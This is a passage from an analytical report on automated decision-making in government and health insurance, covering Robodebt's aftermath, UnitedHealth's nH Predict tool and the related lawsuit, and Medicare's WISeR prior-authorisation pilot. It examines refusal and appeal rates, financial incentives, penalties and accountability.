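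Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected dates for fixed payments. Claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after the first debts. Anyone who missed the registration deadline gets nothing from the new fund.

Robodebt was also unusually well suited to a class action, because averaging was the same legal error in every case. If a more complex system made different mistakes about different people, their lawyers would find it harder to identify a single question for a court to settle.

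### Consequences for officials

A public service inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times (SBS, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*).

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter of its report. They included Scott Morrison, who had approved development of the scheme as social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. Morrison had been entitled to rely on his department's advice,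 according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The anti-corruption commission decided there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because courts can't use key admissions that witnesses made during its investigation. The public learned a lot about what officials had done, but the findings came about a decade after the events began, and taxpayers paid the compensation.

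### Unlawful policy or failed automation?

One can accept all of this and still deny that automation had much to do with it, because an unlawful rule is just as unlawful when clerks apply it by hand. The social policy scholar Paul Henman, whom Carney cites, titled an article *Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure*, and other critics blame a public service too eager to please ministers.

The 2015 pilots support this view. Staff handled those cases manually, but they still used the tax office figures to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond. Their involvement did not protect recipients, because they had instructions to follow the same rule. Carney thinks it is a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, since it mostly automated an existing data match and removed the staff who had investigated the results.

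But the scheme grew so large because the government withdrew those people. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to get through the original 866,857 cases. The automated system sent out 20,000 notices a week. Without automation, the government would have had to hire far more staff, which would have reduced the savings, or investigate far fewer people.

AI capability plays little part in either explanation. Officials chose an unlawful rule, automation let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of people, and weak accountability let it continue after they had reason to know it was wrong. Robodebt is good evidence that an institution can replace human judgment even with very poor technology. It can't show whether an institution with honest officials and effective appeals would keep people involved once software made better decisions than people did.

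Its illegality also brought the scheme down. Carney asks what would happen if a future scheme had all of Robodebt's other features but was legal. If Parliament had authorised averaging, the woman in the example would still have been charged $5,720 for wages she never earned while on benefit, but she could not have won with the argument that succeeded in Amato's case. In Britain, judges criticised how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, assigns earnings to payment periods, but the government refused to redesign the system, partly because of the cost.

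### The legal framework Australia still lacks

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The *Report* also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The *Government Response* accepted every numbered recommendation, at least in principle.

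Reform has gone furthest in the appeals system. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, and its leaders can refer a problem affecting many people to ministers, department heads or an oversight council. The agency concerned then has three months to report what it has done. Carney thinks this prevents the tactics the department used to keep rulings quiet. But a referral doesn't guarantee a remedy, and so few people appeal that a problem may never reach the tribunal. The first stage, an internal review, can also be very slow. Basic Rights Queensland, a legal service, says its clients wait between six months and two years.

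The framework for automation still did not exist in September 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the job of developing rules. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still working on its own version.

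Agencies have continued to automate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes how a system cancelled the income support of 964 job seekers without anyone considering their circumstances, although a 2022 change in the law required those circumstances to be considered. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the department decided to pause such cancellations.

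In November 2025 the government made a new assessment tool mandatory in aged care. Human assessors collect the information, the tool determines how much support the person qualifies for, and the assessors can't override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and received less support. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool, but by July 2026 the lower house had not passed it.

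A new disability insurance bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. This goes further than Robodebt, which only calculated what people owed, because software could also decide which factors matter in a person's case and how much weight to give them.

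## UnitedHealth and nH Predict: refusals that few patients appeal

More than half of the people in Medicare, which is mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. As with Robodebt's false debts, a mistaken refusal to pay for care usually stands unless someone challenges it.

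A patient leaving hospital after a stroke may need weeks of daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer can refuse to pay before the patient is admitted, through a check called prior authorisation, or stop paying partway through the stay. The dispute over nH Predict, a tool used by UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, is mostly about payment that ends early, but most of the published figures are about admissions.

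### How the tool estimates a stay

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care for the insurer's Medicare Advantage patients after they leave the hospital. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described how naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay in post-hospital care. The tool also forecasts how much function the patient will regain and what help the patient will need at home, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

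The tool projected a stay of 16.6 days for one patient admitted in June 2019. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further cover on the 17th day, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The patient was probably insured by another company, since naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019.

The 16.6 days is a prediction based on how long similar patients stayed. Medicare coverage depends on whether this patient still needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only a skilled nursing facility can provide, and other patients' stays can't show that. Some of those stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, in which case the tool would partly be predicting insurers' past decisions.

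### What the lawsuit alleges and what the documents show

In November 2023 the estates of Gene Lokken and another patient sued UnitedHealth. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used a model it knew had a "90% error rate" to override doctors' decisions, and kept doing so because only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal.

The 90 per cent figure is an alleged reversal rate among refusals that patients appealed, though news reports often repeat it as a measurement of nH Predict's accuracy. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 patients, 100 appeal and 90 win. Based on the appeals alone, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if the insurer was right about everyone who didn't appeal, to 99 per cent, if it was wrong about all of them.

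The 0.2 per cent figure is also a poor guide to Medicare Advantage. It resembles one from 2021 for a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). In Medicare Advantage, patients and their doctors appeal more than a tenth of prior authorisation refusals.

Ross and Herman reported that managers wanted patients' stays kept within 1 per cent of the length nH Predict projected. The Senate report, by the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff, found that UnitedHealth refused 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. Its refusal rate for all types of care barely changed. The timing doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the increase, but the staff called their findings troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

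The documents also describe a separate UnitedHealth model for sorting requests, which made reviews faster and increased refusals in tests. Minutes of a 2021 meeting attributed the extra refusals to evidence against coverage that reviewers had previously missed. If that explanation is right, some of the extra refusals were correct.

### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth Group says that only doctors refuse care, and that they assess each patient individually under Medicare's criteria and don't rely on nH Predict. About 1,500 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other clinicians) follow patients during their stays. They can approve more days but not refuse them, and they send doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors.

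The company also says that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which implies that they did before then. According to a January 2022 presentation, coordinators used it "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth told the Senate staff that the presentation was wrong if it meant the tool decided admissions.

nH Predict can influence which patients are refused care even if a doctor signs every refusal. UnitedHealth says the software helps coordinators choose when to review a stay, and that at each review the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor. A patient with a predicted stay of 16 days may therefore face that decision earlier than one with a predicted stay of 25. If managers also judge coordinators by how closely stays match the predictions, coordinators have a reason to refer the patient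 with the shorter prediction even if she is recovering slowly. Comparing the doctors' decisions with the predicted discharge dates would show how often the doctors' own assessments changed the outcome.

naviHealth also appears to refuse plenty of care without this tool. In June 2024 it refused 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's. UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. Both kinds of stay cost more than one in a skilled nursing facility, so an insurer saves more by refusing them, although they also have different admission criteria.

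### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrode them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether the company kept its promise, made in members' policy documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court will therefore not decide whether a particular patient deserved more care.

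The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- the savings UnitedHealth expected in post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth
- how naviHealth evaluates, pays and disciplines the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations on this care
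- what the company's internal AI review board said about the tool

The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what managers told staff but be unable to test whether the predictions were accurate. The order also did not decide the central factual dispute, which is whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

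The case is moving slowly. UnitedHealth obtained more time to produce the documents, first until 29 April, as Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, which is more than four years after the complaint.

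The two sides also disagree about damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

### How often insurers refuse and reverse

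The newest figures come from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, and cover the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2025 these insurers refused 12 per cent of standard prior authorisation requests. UnitedHealth refused 17 per cent, the highest share of the six. The insurers reversed 67 per cent of the standard refusals that were appealed.

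Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025. For 2024, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial refusals, or 7.7 per cent of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed. The 2025 refusal rate isn't directly comparable, because it leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers and is weighted differently.

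Reversals are even more common for admission to skilled nursing facilities. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 19 insurers in June 2024. They refused 12 per cent of requests, patients or providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed. naviHealth refused 14 per cent of requests, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of those refusals that were appealed. By UnitedHealth's account, naviHealth's coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year earlier, so these figures don't measure the tool's accuracy.

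A reversal doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong when the insurer made it. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, cites missing documents as a reason for reversals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may also reverse even reasonable refusals to protect their plans' official star ratings. If an insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there damages the plan's rating.

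A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of errors than appeals do. In 2022 the inspector general published a review of refusals from June 2019, which found that 13 per cent of refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many kinds of care and is now old, but it is far below the reversal rates on appeal.

### How large a penalty would have to be

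Suppose a wrongful refusal saves the insurer *s* if it stands. With probability *r*, an appeal reverses it, and the insurer then pays for the care plus a penalty *P*. The insurer's expected gain from the refusal is

(1 − *r*) × *s* − *r* × *P*

The gain disappears when

*P* = *s*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The probability *r* is the chance that someone appeals a wrongful refusal multiplied by the chance that the appeal succeeds. It corresponds to the chance of a remedy in the earlier reviewer-cost model. The table assumes that wrongly refused patients appeal as often as other refused patients and win as often as the average person who appeals.

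| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | *r* | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 9.8 × *s* |
| Same appeal rate, with the 2025 reversal rate | 11.5% | 67% | 7.7% | 12 × *s* |
| Admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 4.8 × *s* |

Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. If a refusal saved that much, the penalty would have to be about $78,000. The real saving is probably smaller, because a patient who goes home may need other care that the insurer covers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that CVS, a competitor, had estimated internally that 225,000 refusals involving inpatient facilities saved it $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each.

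The result depends heavily on how many of the refusals that patients never appeal were wrong. Of 1,000 refused admissions, patients would appeal 180 and win 171 of those appeals, leaving 820 uncontested. If 13 per cent of those 820 were wrong, as in the inspector general's older sample, 107 wrongful refusals would stand. If all 171 reversals also corrected mistakes, *r* would be 62 per cent and the penalty about $10,000. If none of the 820 were wrong, no penalty would be needed. Reviewing a random sample of the 820 would narrow this range far more than counting more appeals.

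A single penalty also works badly if the insurer can predict who will appeal. With a $78,000 penalty, wrongly refusing a patient who has a 40 per cent chance of winning a reversal costs the insurer $21,600 on average, while refusing one with a 2 per cent chance still gains it about $14,100. In December 2022 a UnitedHealth group discussed using machine learning to identify refusals that patients were likely to appeal. According to the emails, the aim was to make the correct decision early. But if the company took extra care only with those cases, it would decide less carefully for the patients least able to complain.

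### Why patients don't appeal

Someone in a nursing facility may be too ill or confused to dispute a refusal, and her family may not know that she can appeal. Her doctor can appeal for her, but has to find time to assemble the records. If the hospital needs the bed, she may have gone home before the appeal is decided.

When an insurer plans to stop paying during a patient's stay, it generally has to give at least two days' notice, and the patient has until noon on the day before payment stops to request a fast independent review. If she stays and loses the review, she may owe the facility for the extra days. The first notice gives few details, and the insurer has to send a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she must decide whether to appeal before she knows the insurer's exact reasons.

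A successful appeal may not be final, because the insurer can later issue another notice. In 2026 two senators asked UnitedHealth and two competitors how often this happens, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

### Automatic appeals and AI-written letters

Medicare Advantage already sends a prior authorisation refusal to an outside reviewer automatically if the insurer upholds it on appeal. Medicaid managed care and ACA plans do not, and their insurers reverse fewer refusals on appeal, 47 and 43 per cent respectively, compared with 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine appeals more carefully. The patients and services also differ, so this comparison is weak evidence.

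The first stage still depends on the patient or her doctor. If every refusal went to independent review and 95 per cent of the wrongful ones were reversed, the penalty needed for a $16,000 stay would fall from $78,000 to about $840. But reviewers would have had to handle 4.1 million cases in 2024 instead of roughly 470,000, and might have approved refusals without reading them properly. Sending a random tenth of unappealed refusals to independent doctors would cost less, and insurers could not predict which ones would be checked.

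AI can also make appealing easier. Claimable, a start-up that charges patients for AI-assisted appeals, has advertised a success rate above 80 per cent. That doesn't show how much the software helps, because its customers chose to appeal and may have had strong cases. Medicare Advantage patients who appealed in 2024 won about as often without any particular tool. A better test would offer help to a random half of refused patients and compare how many in each half eventually received the care. Even if the letters were no more persuasive than a doctor's, the tools could raise *r* by getting more people to appeal. Insurers could also use AI to answer the appeals, so more letters might not lead to more careful decisions.

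### What the rules require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when reviewing care but forbids the software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about a group of patients, and regulators can inspect the software. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws with similar aims in 2025.

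These laws don't protect people in Lokken's position, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. The federal rules are similar in some respects. Since 2024, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those exist, and a doctor or other suitable clinician must review a refusal based on medical necessity. The Medicare agency told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment and that they must assess the patient's current condition.

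If UnitedHealth's description is accurate, its process already meets that requirement, since nH Predict helps schedule the reviews and a doctor makes any refusal. Rules about who decides also don't change the financial incentive, because a refusal saves the insurer the same amount whether a doctor or a program makes it. Massachusetts has taken a more direct approach for the private plans it regulates. After examining insurers' data, it banned prior authorisation for a wide range of services, including physical therapy, so patients in those plans can start that care without the insurer's permission.

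## Medicare's WISeR pilot: contractors paid from what refusals save

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely made doctors seek approval before treating someone. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began requiring such approval, known as prior authorisation, for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, is due to run until the end of 2031. It targets 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one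 targeted service in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

In each state, one technology company reviews the requests, and CMS encourages these companies to use AI. They earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. UnitedHealth also gains from refusals, but in WISeR the government wrote the incentive into its contracts, and much of the formula is public.

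### From request to appeal

Suppose a woman in Washington state has back pain and her doctor wants to give her a steroid injection. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) and later guidance describe the process:

1. The doctor sends her records to Virtix Health, the state's contractor. He can skip this step and treat her, but Virtix will then review the bill before Medicare pays it.
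2. Virtix checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software can approve it without anyone reading it.
3. Before Virtix can refuse, a clinician with relevant expertise has to review the case.
4. The doctor should get an answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger her.
5. If the answer is no, he can resubmit the request as often as he likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician.
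6. He can also treat her anyway, after warning her in writing that Medicare probably won't pay. Medicare then denies the claim, and either of them can appeal.

Medicare's rules already set what it covers, so most of the remaining judgment comes in the third step. For example, the clinician might have to decide whether physiotherapy counts as a failed treatment if the woman gave it up because it hurt. WISeR lets software approve a request on its own but not refuse one, like the bail compromise in which a score could be used to release people but never to jail them.

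In Medicare Advantage a patient can appeal the refusal itself, but under WISeR she can't appeal until she has had the treatment, which she may have to pay for herself. If she can't afford that risk, her doctor can only resubmit the request, and the same contractor will decide it.

### What a refusal is worth

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the payment for each refusal that stands. In symbols, it is

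*B* × (1 − *d*) × *k* × *q*

where *B* is Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that region, *d* is a discount for claims Medicare would have refused anyway, *k* is the contractor's share and *q* is a quality adjustment. Nerve stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024. CMS gives 3 per cent as an example of the discount, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, puts the contractor's share at up to 20 per cent, according to Courthouse News. With those figures and full marks for quality, refusing one stimulator earns the contractor about $3,340.

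| What happens | Contractor | Medicare | Patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request approved | Earns nothing | Pays for the treatment | Gets the treatment |
| Request refused, doctor gives up | Earns a share of the saving | Keeps the rest | Goes without, or tries something else |
| Refused, then approved on resubmission | Earns nothing and bears the cost of both reviews | Pays for the treatment | Gets the treatment late |
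| Refused, treated anyway, appeal fails | Keeps its share | Keeps the rest | May owe the bill |
| Refused, treated anyway, appeal succeeds | Returns its share | Pays for the treatment | Has the treatment covered |

Several rules discourage contractors from refusing too often. CMS pays a contractor only once for the same patient, service and doctor within 120 days, however many times the contractor refuses. It audits decisions and cuts the pay of contractors that are slow or inaccurate. It can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot.

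Losing the fee on appeal is a weak deterrent. The earlier formula for insurers showed that wrongful refusals stop being profitable only if each reversal carries a penalty *P* on top of the cost of the care. WISeR has no such penalty for an individual case. A contractor that loses an appeal earns roughly what it would have earned by approving the request, minus the cost of the extra review. If appeals reverse one in ten wrongful refusals, wrongly refusing a stimulator still earns about $3,000 on average before review costs.

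The quality adjustment could matter more, because it applies to all of a contractor's fees. But EFF (2026), which sued to obtain CMS's guide to these scores, reports that a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose a contractor earns $1,000 for each of 1,000 correct refusals, or $1 million. If it adds 200 wrongful refusals that nobody reverses, and CMS cuts its fees by 10 per cent, it still earns $1.08 million. The threat of removal from the pilot therefore has to be the main deterrent to wrongful refusals.

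Requiring a clinician to review refusals discourages contractors from refusing cheap treatments. If an injection costs Medicare $300, refusing it earns the contractor about $58. A twenty-minute review by a doctor paid $150 an hour costs $50, and reviewing a second request would turn the remaining $8 into a loss. The contractor would do better to let software approve the injection, or to have the doctor spend five minutes on the file.

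CMS also has mixed incentives as an auditor, since Medicare keeps most of what a wrongful refusal saves.

### The government's case

Doctors also have a financial interest, because traditional Medicare pays them for each service. A doctor who recommends an injection usually earns money from giving it. CMS cites an estimate that about 25 per cent of American health spending is wasteful. A narrower estimate, from Medicare's advisory commission, is that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* points out that unnecessary procedures can also cause pain, bleeding and infection.

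CMS chose services that already had published coverage rules, and left out emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. It also plans to exempt doctors whose requests nearly always meet the rules, and has suggested a threshold of 90 per cent approval. However, according to EFF, a planning document from June 2025 listed more urgent services, including cancer treatment and air ambulances, as possible additions in later years.

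The clearest sign of a problem was spending on skin substitutes. In traditional Medicare, it rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, when it made up 83 per cent of spending on all the targeted services. The rise came mostly from higher prices, which prior authorisation doesn't change. On the day WISeR began, CMS separately imposed a much lower price nationwide, which it expected to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90 per cent. Any estimate of the pilot's savings has to exclude that fall. KFF found that spending on the other targeted services had grown only 6.6 per cent in five years, although slow growth doesn't show that the care was needed.

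### Refusals and missing letters

CMS does not appear to have published refusal or appeal rates for the whole pilot. Lawmakers asked for these rates for each state in June 2026, according to the Office of Representative DelBene (2026). The available figures come from contractors, news reports and the records EFF obtained, and cover only parts of the pilot.

In Texas, contractor Cohere Health initially approved about 62 per cent of requests, and 84 per cent after doctors reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Doctors therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that didn't pass at first. The review was substantive, even though the reviewers' employer earned nothing from those approvals. It's less clear how far the doctors disagreed with the software, because it may have been passing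 on cases it couldn't settle rather than recommending refusal.

Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told Think Global Health that it approves 88 per cent of requests immediately. In Washington, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Both companies are paid under the same formula, so the formula alone can't explain the difference. Their software, staff or mix of requests must also matter. Resubmissions may matter too, since a single patient can account for several refusals.

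Some doctors got no answer at all for weeks. In late October 2026, EFF's lawsuit brought out letters in which CMS had confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes them:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February. Some were 23 days old.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, CMS wrote on 27 February.
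- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start, having joined the pilot about a month after the others. It said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

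The letters don't show how many patients went without care they needed. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, hospitals said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, later published the survey. Approvals may have been faster elsewhere. West reports in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* that Cohere told the Texas Medical Association its online process was working quickly.

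A patient who receives a blank letter has notice of a decision but no reasons for it, and one whose letter never arrives has neither. Delay also harms the patient more than the contractor. If the doctor gives up waiting, the contractor avoids the cost of a review, though CMS can penalise it for being late.

### Fewer treatments

Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and their colleagues published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records covering more than 300 million patients, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. They compared how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted services in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country, from two years before the pilot to six months after it began.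 For example, if monthly injections had stayed level elsewhere but fallen from 1,000 to 850 in the pilot states, they would attribute the 15 per cent fall to WISeR.

| Fall in use compared with other states | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | All six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steroid injections for back pain | about 21% | about 9% | 15% |
| Other targeted services | 21% | 18% | nearly 20% |

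Use did not fall for services that CMS had planned to include but left out. This makes it less likely that some other change in those states caused the drop.

The researchers can't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Health records show that a patient didn't have an injection, but someone would have to examine her case to know whether she should have had one. The smaller effect on injections in the second quarter is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the contractors solved their early problems, that doctors learned what the paperwork required, or both. Some patients whose requests were backlogged in February may also have had their injections in April, which would make the first quarter look worse and the second look better.

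Barnett, a doctor, wonders whether the paperwork is worthwhile if it barely changes who gets care. If doctors have only learned which words get a request approved, the pilot will have added work without improving anyone's judgment.

### How much of this is due to AI?

Prior authorisation, AI and the payment of contractors from what refusals save all began at the same time in the pilot states, and the comparison states had none of these for the targeted services. The *JAMA* study therefore measures the combined effect of all three.

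Prior authorisation can reduce treatment without the other two. CMS had already introduced it for a few hospital outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections. Medicare spent $51 million on five of these services between July and December 2019, and $35 million in the same months of 2023. CMS attributes only part of the fall to prior authorisation, and the pandemic came between the two periods. Regional contractors handled the requests, and Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews, however many claims they refuse. An evaluation of another prior authorisation programme, for regular ambulance trips, found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

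The approval requirement can also harm patients who are not refused. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him he needed approval first, so he had to return about a month later and drove ten hours in total. Slow processing by a human clerk could have caused the same delay.

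AI probably contributes most clearly by speeding up approvals, since a company whose staff had to read every request would struggle to approve 88 per cent of them immediately. Even this speed may owe little to recent progress in AI. An engineer at one of the contractors told Think Global Health that the AI does little more than the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. He also claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions, which contradicts CMS's description of the process.

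Comparing Ohio with the other five states in the pilot's first weeks might help to separate the effect of refusals from the effect of having to request approval. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. If it did, Innovaccer refused nobody in Ohio during that time, so any early fall in treatment there came from paperwork, delay or doctors not bothering to ask.

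A better test would assign requests at random to three groups. Regional contractors would review the first group without AI, and technology companies would review the other two with it. Medicare would cover the cost of reviewing the first two groups and pay a share of savings only for the third. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of using technology companies and their AI, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the payment formula.

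### Who makes the decision?

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had to decide whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. Federal agencies must submit new rules, but not procedural ones that don't substantially affect outsiders. The health department argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance, that taking part was voluntary and that coverage hadn't changed.

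GAO disagreed. Its *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concludes that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims from the regional contractors to the technology companies. The regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they have to follow the company's decision. The pilot is voluntary for the companies, but doctors in the six states can't avoid it if they want Medicare to pay for these services.

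GAO noted that a licensed clinician must make every refusal, but this didn't change its conclusion, because the authority at issue had moved to a different organisation and the clinician works within that organisation. GAO also considered that a company with different technology and a financial interest in refusals might decide claims differently. It did not find that the companies were refusing too many claims, and said the pilot's effects on coverage were still unclear.

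### Lawsuits, votes and money

GAO's decision allowed opponents to force a Senate vote on repealing the pilot. On 16 July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up the repeal. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that some lawmakers had argued WISeR was delaying care for older people.

The senators voted before EFF had published any of CMS's records. EFF had asked for them on 29 January and sued on 25 March. It released about 1,000 pages on 8 September. The letters to the contractors followed in October, when the earliest problems they described were about nine months old.

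Unlike Robodebt's Ombudsman, a group that sues for records can get contracts and internal emails instead of relying on an agency's summary of them. But EFF can't question the contractors or impose consequences, so it meets only part of Bovens's definition of a forum. It also opposes the pilot's design, and the complaints it highlights aren't a representative sample. The records released so far contain far more about pay and delays than about AI. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but its list of what CMS has released so far includes none.

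Congress could still stop the pilot by refusing to fund it. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

That law expires on 11 December 2026, but a lapse in funding wouldn't necessarily stop WISeR. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre responsible for it, said during the October 2025 government shutdown that Congress had already funded the centre's pilots separately, according to the Society of Interventional Radiology's *Health Policy Affairs*. Opponents would therefore probably need an explicit ban in the next spending law. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which may improve the chances of a ban, but the president would still have to sign it or Congress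 would have to override his veto.

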